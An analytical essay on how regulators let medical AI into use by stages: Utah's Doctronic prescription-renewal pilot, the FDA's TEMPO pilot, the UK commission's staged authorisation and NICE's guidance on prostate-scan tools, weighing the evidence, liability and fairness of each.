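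There is much less evidence for any single drug. If one patient in 50 takes the blood thinner apixaban, the first two phases will include about 25 such patients. Even with no errors, the true error rate for apixaban could be around 12%. Counting 250 renewals in each category, as the press described, would be better because finding no errors would then bound the rate at 1.2% for blood thinners as a group.

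Doctronic's record includes 13 flagged renewals in 600, which would be consistent with a true rate of roughly 1.2% to 3.7%. The flags were for concerns about renewals, not injuries to patients, and the concerns may have been mild. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page rated no disagreement as worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". Doctors make mistakes with renewals too, but the pilot has no comparison group of patients who renewed in the usual way, so it can't show whether the AI makes more mistakes than doctors do.

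### Does agreement with a doctor measure safety?

The doctors' reviews were only a partial check on the AI, because the doctors judged each case on the information the AI had collected. Suppose a patient on apixaban has had black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, and the chatbot doesn't ask about them. The AI approves the renewal, the doctor sees nothing wrong, and the pilot records an agreement. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, made a similar point to Utah's medical licensing board in June. It also warned of "automation bias", clinicians' tendency to trust a computer's recommendations too much. A doctor who has approved 50 sensible renewals in a row may not read the next one closely.

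Disagreement is an imperfect measure too, because a doctor who asks for one more blood test may simply be cautious. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other.

That finding creates a problem for Utah's second renewal pilot, with Legion, which covers only psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. This time the state set pass marks. Doctors must agree with Legion's AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. If the state counts agreement in the same way for both companies, Doctronic would have failed the first test with 91%, and even with 97%. But if doctors agree with each other only about 91% of the time, a human doctor would fail too. Doctors may agree more often in Legion's pilot because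 it covers a narrower group of drugs. If they don't, a company could most easily reach 98% by hiring reviewers who seldom object.

Utah could measure safety more directly. A doctor outside the company could interview a random sample of patients and read their full records before seeing the AI's decision. Physicians in the Nigerian study similarly saw the same patients as the health workers. Evaluators could also add invented cases with a known danger and count how many the AI and the reviewers miss, and contact patients a month or two later to ask about side effects and hospital visits.

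Doctronic's evidence before the launch had similar limits. The company had compared its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care visits and found that their treatment plans matched in 99.2%. But urgent care mostly deals with new problems, whereas a renewal depends on how a long-term illness has changed.

Relying on agreement can also encourage a company to make its AI less careful. Doctors thought the AI had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Approving all of those cases would have raised the AI's approval rate from 72% to about 81%. Many of those patients would have welcomed this, but the earlier results would not show how safely the retuned AI handles the extra cases. State officials seem to understand this. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with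 AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes them as saying "we aren't rushing" to reduce overcaution.

### The licensing board asks for a suspension

The state's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started. In a letter of 20 April, 11 of its 14 members called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical decision about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without that review may stay on the wrong treatment for years.

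Officials refused the next day. They replied that a doctor was approving every renewal in phase one, that medical specialists had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory and that it should have agreed on the letter in a public meeting.

The state was probably right not to suspend the pilot. In phase one, an AI error could reach a patient only if a doctor missed it, and stopping would have ended the collection of evidence. But this defence doesn't cover phase three, which worried the board most, or explain why the state had left the board out. Doctronic had promised in its proposal to share its benchmark results with the board. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversaw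 the programme.

Doctors also have a financial interest in continuing to handle renewals, which bring patients in for paid visits. But *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), in *JAMA Health Forum*, notes that doctors use expiring prescriptions to get patients in for other checks. Without those checks, a problem such as high blood sugar could go undiscovered even if an AI renewed every prescription correctly.

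The state and the board later set up a joint working group.

### Blood tests the AI can't see

Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy has dispensed. It doesn't reliably show that a patient's kidneys are failing, that a hospital stopped a drug last week or that the patient is pregnant. Critics therefore wanted the state to let Doctronic renew a prescription only when it could read the patient's health record. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered three options:

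- Require the record, or a free video appointment with a Doctronic doctor, before any AI renewal.
- Make Doctronic recommend one or the other on a patient's first or second visit, and note the reason if the patient declines both.
- Change nothing.

The office recommended the second, arguing that a strict rule would exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help, since about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It also pointed out that ordinary care often doesn't meet the critics' standard. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of up to about 30 days without asking the prescriber, and busy clinics often approve renewals from a queue without looking closely at recent tests.

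These are fair points, though the office admitted that long-term illness is where past records matter most, and that a pharmacist or emergency doctor at least sees the patient. The office's claim in the memorandum that the drug list leaves out drugs needing routine laboratory monitoring is less convincing. The list includes levothyroxine for the thyroid and sacubitril-valsartan for heart failure, and patients need blood tests to use either safely. The memorandum itself calls for current laboratory results before the AI renews certain blood thinners, and for a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a diuretic.

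The original list also included flecainide, one of the heart-rhythm drugs that increased deaths in the CAST trial. The office proposed removing it. The slides for the licensing board mention one removal, and Fierce Healthcare later counted 191 drugs, so flecainide was probably removed.

Rules for individual drugs make more sense than one rule for the whole list. The AI can renew an allergy tablet without a full medical record, but it shouldn't renew a blood thinner without recent kidney results. Four researchers wrote in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August, as quoted in Nonalgorithmic: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." For example, the AI can't alert a doctor to a dangerous potassium level if it doesn't have the test result.

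### Who answers for a mistake

When a doctor renews the wrong drug, the patient knows whom to complain to, the doctor can lose their licence, and the doctor's insurer can pay damages. The *JAMA Internal Medicine* article argues that automated renewal spreads responsibility for such an error among the developer, a doctor who reviewed an earlier batch of cases, the state agency, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms of service.

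The sandbox agreement mainly suspends professional discipline and preserves a harmed patient's right to sue. As long as Doctronic keeps to the agreement, the state won't treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice. It also won't discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that relied on the AI, if that doctor had no direct contact with the patient. This matters little in phase one, when a doctor reads every case, but in phase three the named prescriber could be a doctor who never saw the request and whose licence is not at risk.

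Doctronic's terms of service weakened patients' right to sue. They said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied any doctor–patient relationship and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the cap would nearly always be $200. In May the state asked the company to drop the malpractice clause and stop applying the cap to AI renewals. The slides list clearer liability terms among the pilot's improvements, but the *JAMA Internal Medicine* article still described a cap and compulsory arbitration at the end of August, so it isn't clear how much had changed.

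Doctronic carries malpractice insurance for the AI, but it is unclear whether the company bears the same responsibility as a doctor. Courts "have not worked that out", according to Michelle Mello, a health-law professor quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. A patient might also struggle to prove a claim, because the agreement exempts Doctronic from the usual duty to keep medical records and give patients copies, though the company must log every decision the AI makes. The state could fix much of this by requiring Doctronic to give patients their logs on request and to accept the liability of an ordinary prescriber.

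### More companies, and first prescriptions

On 5 October 2026 the state announced a larger set of pilots with outside evaluators. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) lists prescription renewals, acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) names the companies as Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI. *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (Utah News Dispatch, 2026) reports that the state also signed contracts with University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health. Both health systems presumably hold full records for many of their patients, so fewer blood tests might go unseen.

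KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that an AI may now issue a patient's first prescription for acne, though doctors must review every case. Nine months earlier, officials had stressed that the Doctronic pilot involved no new prescriptions. Mello had warned of such "scope creep", in which approval for one use soon leads to others. But the state at least started the new task with full review, instead of treating good results on renewals as evidence about diagnosis.

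Utah hasn't decided what should replace the sandbox. The slides suggest four models: AI working under a doctor's supervision, a licence with a "digital residency", structured clinical trials, and monitoring throughout a product's life. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania, who criticised the state's approach in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026), wants something like a licence. A licence would set a common standard, but only a trial with a comparison group could show whether patients do better. In the spring, the state said it had no robust evidence yet of any benefit. Poor adherence to medicines is linked to an estimated 125,000 American deaths a year, so the benefit could be large, but nobody knows how many of those deaths easier renewals would prevent.

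### When a system should go back a phase

The state can modify or cancel Doctronic's pilot at any time, but the agreement doesn't specify any results that would automatically return the AI to an earlier phase. Officials would have to decide after something had gone wrong, while the company and its patients objected to any loss of service. It would be better to set the rule for returning to an earlier phase in advance.

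If the AI approves a renewal that seriously injures someone, and the warning signs were available to it, even one such case should send doctors back to checking every renewal of that type of drug until someone finds the cause. A major new version of the model, or any retuning that makes it approve more cases, should also return to phase one. Adding a drug to the list need only restart the checks for that drug.

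For less serious errors, the state needs a threshold. Suppose it would tolerate safety concerns in 0.5% of renewals, and independent doctors check 200 random renewals a month. At that rate, they would flag an average of one a month. If four or more flags in a month sent the AI back a phase, a system with a 0.5% rate would be sent back about once every four or five years. A system with a 2% rate would have a better than even chance of being sent back in any given month, and about a 92% chance within three months.

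Phase three as written would be much slower to catch unsafe renewals. Doctronic's AI completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, or about 67 a month, so a 10% sample would be about seven a month. If 2% of renewals were unsafe, reviewers would see one roughly every seven months, and that patient would already have the drug. The state should therefore require a minimum number of checks each month as well as a percentage. At Doctronic's present volume, that would mean checking every renewal.

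## US and UK schemes for letting medical AI in by stages

Utah can suspend its own rules for Doctronic, but it can't let a company sell a medical device that lacks the required FDA authorisation. In late 2025 the FDA opened a route for some of these devices, the Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) pilot. The UK government has since accepted a plan to introduce new AI into its health service in stages, probably beginning with the hospitals best prepared to supervise it. Compassionate use starts with the sickest patients, but TEMPO and the British plan start somewhere safer, so they may reach those patients last.

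### How TEMPO works

TEMPO relies on enforcement discretion, a regulator's decision not to enforce a rule that still applies. A company normally can't offer a device for a medical use until the FDA authorises that use. Under TEMPO, the company asks the FDA to state that it doesn't intend to enforce this rule, or the rules on clinical studies of devices, while the company collects data.

The pilot depends on ACCESS, a new Medicare payment model. ACCESS opened in July 2026 with more than 150 healthcare organisations and will run for ten years, according to The Next Web's *The FDA just picked its first company to sell an unauthorised device*. Medicare pays them based on whether their patients' health measurably improves, not on the number of appointments. A TEMPO company may offer its unauthorised device only through these organisations. To get the device, a patient therefore needs Medicare,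 a listed condition and a clinician whose organisation has joined ACCESS and chosen it.

The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* lists the conditions in four groups:

| Group | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Early cardio-kidney-metabolic | High blood pressure, abnormal cholesterol, prediabetes, obesity |
| Cardio-kidney-metabolic | Diabetes, chronic kidney disease, disease of the arteries |
| Musculoskeletal | Chronic pain |
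| Behavioural health | Depression, anxiety |

The FDA plans to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each group, or about 40 in total, but its guidance for applicants sets no limit on the number of patients. One popular device could reach tens of thousands of people, so capping the number of manufacturers does much less to contain an unknown danger than a limit of 3,000 patients would.

A company goes through roughly these steps:

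1. It emails the FDA a description of the device, the proposed use and the rules it wants the agency not to enforce.
2. The FDA asks some of the applicants for more, including safety data, a reason to expect benefit, a plan for limiting risks and goals for the device's performance.
3. The FDA selects companies and decides which rules to leave unenforced for each device.
4. The company supplies the device and reports on side effects, new risks and progress, perhaps every six months.
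5. It uses the data to apply for marketing authorisation.

The device must be a finished product for use under a clinician's supervision, and the FDA excludes any that could pose a serious risk to patients. The FDA expects every company to reach the fifth step but doesn't promise to approve the application. The Next Web points out that nobody has specified what happens to a device, or to the patients using it, if the data are inconclusive.

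The FDA may leave some rules unenforced, including those on informed consent and ethics boards. ACCESS organisations must still get what The Next Web calls "enhanced consent". They have to tell patients that the device is part of an FDA pilot and that the agency will receive some of their data. Consent to research would ordinarily also cover foreseeable risks and alternative treatments.

A company in the TEMPO pilot might supply thousands of patients without the ethics review and outside doctor's assessment that compassionate use requires for a single patient. FDA staff do examine each company's plan, and these devices should be less dangerous. But the FDA also designed the pilot and presumably wants it to succeed, so an outside reviewer would be useful.

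*CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that Medicare will expand ACCESS to cover chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), substance use disorder and help with quitting tobacco. The FDA's list for TEMPO still has the original four groups. If the FDA adds the same conditions, it will find its exclusion of serious risk harder to apply, because a bad recommendation could quickly endanger someone with advanced lung disease.

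### The first four companies

The FDA (2026) announced the first participant, the glucose-monitor maker Dexcom, on 22 July. Three more companies had joined by 21 August, according to *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* (Becker's Behavioral Health).

| Company | Device | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Dexcom | Glucose readings with AI advice, also used for screening | People with, or possibly with, prediabetes or type 2 diabetes |
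| Cadence | Software that helps doctors and nurses adjust blood pressure medicines | Adults with stage 2 hypertension |
| Limbic | Talking therapy by telephone with an AI voice agent | People with significant depression or anxiety |
| SonderMind | A smartphone app used alongside therapy or medication | Adults of 22 and over with moderate depression or anxiety |

Cadence and Limbic use generative AI, for which the FDA has no formal guidance. MedTech Dive reports that patient groups have asked the agency for broader oversight of generative AI in mental health care. The pilot is only for manufacturers based in the US, but MedTech Dive describes Limbic as a London company. Limbic presumably qualifies through an American subsidiary, since the FDA mainly requires a US legal entity with a tax number and the device's records at a registered site.

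When the FDA launched the pilot, it gave prediabetes, back strain and depression as examples of suitable conditions, and described prediabetes as "low-acuity". The devices it has chosen involve somewhat more risk. Stage 2 hypertension is the more severe of the two usual grades of high blood pressure, and too high a dose of medication can make an older person faint and break a hip. A voice agent could fail to notice that a caller has become suicidal. Clinicians supervise both products, and the FDA must have judged that this makes the remaining risk acceptable. That risk depends on how closely the clinicians supervise, and one who oversees hundreds of calls can't listen to them all.

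The mental health products also exclude many of the people who need help most. SonderMind's app is not for anyone who is suicidal, manic or psychotic, or who has post-traumatic stress disorder. Limbic's service excludes people with several conditions and works only in English. Excluding people with certain conditions is a sensible precaution for untested software. But some users will become suicidal after they start, and data from a carefully screened group will show little about how the software responds to them.

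### Companies propose their own safety limits

In TEMPO, the manufacturer drafts the plan for limiting risks, the performance goals, the statistical analysis and the reporting schedule. Companies therefore help set the standards the FDA will judge them by, and they have an interest in goals they can easily meet.

A goal that looks demanding can be easy to meet. Suppose 1,000 people join a blood pressure programme because one reading put them over the limit, and 300 of them were having an unusually high day. At the next reading, about 300 will be back under the limit even if the software does nothing. A company that had promised to bring a quarter of its patients under control would therefore meet its goal. The organisation treating them might also earn its payment, unless Medicare adjusts for readings that fall on their own.

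The FDA lets manufacturers take part in ACCESS, so the treating organisation and the manufacturer will sometimes be the same company. Such a company could choose the patients, treat them, report their results to the FDA and collect Medicare's payment for their improvement.

The law firm Hogan Lovells, in an analysis summarised by The Next Web, called TEMPO a "side door" to the market because companies may be able to use and promote their products commercially in ways that device law ordinarily forbids. A TEMPO company can also earn revenue, while expanded access only lets companies recover their costs, so it may be in less of a hurry to finish. Hogan Lovells also noted that companies have made little use of real-world data in device applications, so the value of TEMPO's evidence is uncertain.

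The arrangement is not very unusual, because drug companies also write the plans for their own trials. They know the product best, and the FDA can demand changes or refuse. Under TEMPO, the FDA at least asks for performance goals in advance, whereas Utah's agreement with Doctronic had no pass marks. The FDA could answer most of the criticism by publishing each company's agreed goals before the first patient starts.

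The FDA could also ask for a comparison group. If 40 organisations wanted a device, the FDA could let 20 of them, chosen at random, start six months before the others. High first readings would fall back equally in both groups, so any extra improvement among the early starters would probably be due to the device. The company would lose some revenue but have much better evidence for its application. Without such a group, TEMPO's data will have the same weaknesses as other feedback from early adopters.

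### Learner plates for AI

In September 2026 a UK national commission proposed a scheme for medical AI similar to the one for learner drivers in Britain, who display a red "L" on the car and drive with an experienced person beside them. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's regulator of drugs and devices, had set up the commission a year earlier under two practising doctors, Alastair Denniston and Henrietta Hughes.

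The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes the proposal, called staged authorisation. National Health Service (NHS) hospitals or clinics would first use a new model under close supervision and tight limits. The MHRA would grant fuller authorisation once the model had performed safely in practice, and monitoring would continue for as long as it was in use. The commission hopes this would give British patients some promising models before patients in any other country.

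Unlike the FDA in TEMPO, the MHRA would grant a limited authorisation at the start. That seems better for patients because the regulator could attach conditions and enforce them. The commission also wants the MHRA to be able to fine companies that break the law.

Current British rules suit products that rarely change. In March, the commission discussed handling updates by having manufacturers specify in advance what they plan to change and how they will test it. The regulator could then approve the plan instead of reviewing every new version. This would work for routine retraining but not for unforeseen changes.

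The MHRA would also have to stop companies from using self-declaration to avoid the learner stage. Many companies declare their own AI products to be Class I, the lowest-risk category, and register them without an outside assessment. A company could justify that classification by making only modest claims about what its product does. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the commission thinks some of these products need more oversight before anyone uses them.

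### Readiness as a condition of access

According to HTN, a new model could enter the NHS through partnerships with providers that show enough "AI readiness". The MHRA's *Summary minutes* (2026) from the commission's March meeting define this as having the systems, digital infrastructure, governance and skills to deploy AI safely. The members considered a tiered accreditation scheme in which the most ready providers would get new systems earlier. Denniston stressed that the scheme was only a prompt for discussion and that nobody was actively developing it. The September report kept readiness as a condition for the staged route and recommended a "toolbox" that providers can use to assess themselves.

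There is a good argument for choosing hospitals this way. ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from the University of Cambridge, argues that safety depends on who uses a model, where and for what, as well as on the model itself. Penda's experience in Nairobi supports this. The company needed observers in its clinics and its own engineers to find out why its assistant was having little effect and to fix it. A hospital without such people might have kept using an ineffective tool for months.

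But readiness is hard to measure. A hospital can have an AI committee and a risk policy while its staff accept whatever the AI recommends, and ai@cam warns that human oversight can become superficial in this way. A more informative test would be to add deliberately wrong recommendations to a practice run and count how many the staff catch. Self-assessment is also a weak basis for deciding which hospitals to admit, because a hospital that wants a new tool has a reason to overrate itself, much as transplant hospitals had a reason to make their patients look sicker.

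The commission also recommended that contracts between manufacturers and providers set out who controls which risks, so that front-line staff don't carry all the responsibility. At the March meeting, members insisted that a hospital's readiness should not relieve the manufacturer of its duty to show that the product is safe.

### What the public asked for

The commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people, including patients, clinicians and companies. In findings published earlier in the year, 73% of respondents disagreed that the current rules are enough to ensure safety and performance, and 65% saw a need for more monitoring of products already in use (HTN, 2026). Patients and members of the public who answered the call for evidence wanted consent and clarity about AI's role in care (HTN, 2026). The staged route fits the demand for safety and monitoring, because new models would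 start under close supervision and monitoring would continue after full authorisation.

The Health Foundation, a charity, and the polling company Ipsos also ran workshops with 78 people in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. The workshops produced five principles. Participants cared most about accuracy and considered human oversight essential. They wanted regulation proportionate to risk and said AI should not lead to worse care for any group.

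Starting with the best-prepared hospitals could satisfy that last principle, read literally, because patients elsewhere would keep the care they already have. In the foreword to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), the commission's leaders set a harder test. They want AI to narrow inequalities, and ask readers to view every recommendation in that light. If a tool works and only the best-prepared hospitals have it, the gap between their patients and others widens until the other hospitals catch up.

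The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) confirms that the UK government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October. Draft proposals are due by the end of 2026 and a full plan by spring 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *UK backs all health AI proposals in commission report* (2026). On staged authorisation, the government has committed only to "exploring" new pathways. The MHRA has three more years of funding for AI Airlock, its regulatory sandbox for medical AI, where companies will test ways of monitoring devices in use.

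Jennifer Dixon, who runs the Health Foundation and sat on the commission, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to introduce AI safely and monitor it. If few hospitals have that capacity and those skills, the first stage will be small, however many models the MHRA authorises.

### Five tools for reading prostate scans

The NHS already has a way of paying for promising products while evidence is still coming in. In October the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on what to fund, published draft guidance on AI that marks suspicious areas on MRI scans of the prostate. pharmaphorum's *Five AI tools to spot prostate cancer backed for NHS use* (2026) names the products:

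| NICE's draft advice | Products |
|---|---|
| NHS may use them for two years while collecting evidence | AI-Rad Companion Prostate MR, DeepHealth Prostate, ProstatID, Prostate Intelligence, QP-Prostate |
| More research needed first | hProstate, mdProstate |

During the two years, the five companies must show how accurate their tools are in ordinary use and how the tools affect the number of biopsies, waits for diagnosis, radiologists' workload and patients' outcomes. NICE's guidance was still open for comment, so the list may change.

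Two years should be long enough to see whether patients wait less or have fewer biopsies, but it is much too short to measure deaths, because prostate cancer usually grows slowly. Many of these cancers never need treatment, so a tool that finds more of them may do harm. The Swedish breast-screening trial also left this problem unresolved. Prabhakar Rajan, a urologist at Queen Mary University of London, cautioned that spotting abnormalities well is not the same as improving patients' outcomes.

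NICE's approach has a fixed end date and lists the evidence companies must provide, which makes it firmer than TEMPO in some respects. But if hospitals choose when to adopt the tools, the keenest and best equipped will probably go first, and their results will make the tools look better than they are. NICE could prevent this by asking hospitals that plan to adopt a tool to start in a random order.

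### The case for starting with safer patients and stronger hospitals

| Scheme | Who goes first | Who waits or is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Compassionate use | Seriously ill patients with no satisfactory alternative | Patients who have another treatment or can join a trial |
| TEMPO | Medicare patients with common long-term conditions | People for whom the device would be too risky |
| UK staged authorisation | Patients of providers that show AI readiness | Patients of less prepared providers |

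Most people in TEMPO have other treatments, such as blood pressure tablets or an ordinary therapist. If a device fails, a clinician can usually switch them back before much harm is done, whereas a dying patient may have no time to switch. The same reasoning favors strong hospitals, which are more likely to notice a fault and to have someone who can turn the software off.

Harm is also easier to see among people who are not very ill. Suppose researchers follow 1,000 patients and know from past records how many usually die in a year:

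| | Mildly ill | Severely ill |
|---|---|---|
| Usual number of deaths | 10 | 300 |
| Range that chance could easily produce | 4–17 | 272–328 |
| Deaths if the AI kills 10 people | 20 | 310 |
| Deaths if the AI prevents a third of deaths | about 7 | 200 |

Ten extra deaths would stand out in the mild group and disappear in the severe one, as deaths from the herpes drug IUDR did.

The last row supports starting with sicker patients instead. Preventing a third of deaths would be a major benefit in either group, but in the mild group it would be hard to distinguish from chance. A pilot that starts with safer patients can therefore detect danger fairly early but will struggle to prove that anybody lives longer. It will have to rely on substitute measures such as blood sugar or blood pressure, which can be badly misleading, as the CAST trial showed.

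### The case against

TEMPO relaxes the rules for illnesses where waiting does patients the least harm, whereas Montazerhodjat and Lo's calculations supported leniency for the deadliest diseases. The comparison isn't exact, because their method didn't account for the FDA's deliberate choice of low-risk devices. It still suggests that a pilot limited to common long-term conditions misses the patients for whom speed matters most.

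Those patients can still ask for compassionate use, but the company must agree. A company earning money from Medicare patients may not want to risk a bad result in someone much sicker.

In the British plan, the people who wait are those whose local hospital is short of money or staff. They are not necessarily the sickest, since large teaching hospitals with good IT also treat many very ill patients. The wait could be long because, although a regulator can lift a safety cap in a day, a hospital without modern records and trained staff may need years to become ready, and no rule requires anyone to help it.

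Evidence from strong hospitals may not apply to weak ones either. A tool might pass its learner stage in five teaching hospitals, then go on general release and be used in a small hospital with no radiologist on site at night. Its first test in that setting would be on the small hospital's patients, with less supervision than the teaching hospitals had.

### Reserved places and paid support

The regulator could reserve part of the first stage for hospitals that don't yet meet the standard, and pay to help them meet it. Whether this would be worthwhile depends on how much the help achieves. Here are some invented figures for serious harms per 1,000 patients:

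| | Prevented by the AI | Caused by the AI | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong hospital | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Weak hospital, no support | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Weak hospital, with support | 2.4 | 0.2 | 2.2 |

The weak hospital has more errors for the AI to prevent, but without support its staff act on fewer of the good recommendations and catch fewer of the bad ones. On these figures, a regulator should start with the weak hospital if it can pay for support there, and otherwise with the strong one. If the support costs £200,000 a year and the hospital treats 20,000 patients, adding support would prevent another 34 serious harms a year beyond those the AI prevents alone, at about £6,000 each.

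Coaching and faster software roughly halved the share of Penda's visits that ended with an unresolved alert, but Penda was already a well-run company, so support might achieve much less elsewhere. The commission's members said in March that providers would need incentives to move up the tiers of any accreditation scheme. Incentives alone would mostly reward hospitals that can already afford to improve, so the poorest ones would need money and staff first.

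If the first stage had 20 places, the MHRA could reserve five for less prepared hospitals in areas with long waits for a specialist, and draw lots among those willing to take part. The reservation matters because these hospitals couldn't win the ordinary places. Five hospitals would be too few to prove that a tool saves lives, but enough to show whether staff there can use it and what help they need. The MHRA would have to keep that help in place at general release, since the results would not show how the tool performs without it.

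For some tools, patients could benefit before their own hospital is ready. A better-prepared hospital could run neighbouring hospitals' prostate scans through its software and have its radiologists check the results. The MHRA could make this sharing a condition of early access. It would not work for a tool like Penda's assistant, which has to run where the clinician is working.

TEMPO could similarly reserve places for sicker patients. Once a device's first reports showed no serious problem, the FDA could let a small number of excluded patients use it under a specialist's supervision, with their results recorded separately. Limbic's telephone service, for example, might admit people with more complicated illness if their own therapist listened to every call. Suicidal patients should probably be admitted even later, because one missed warning could be fatal and they need a person available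 at once.
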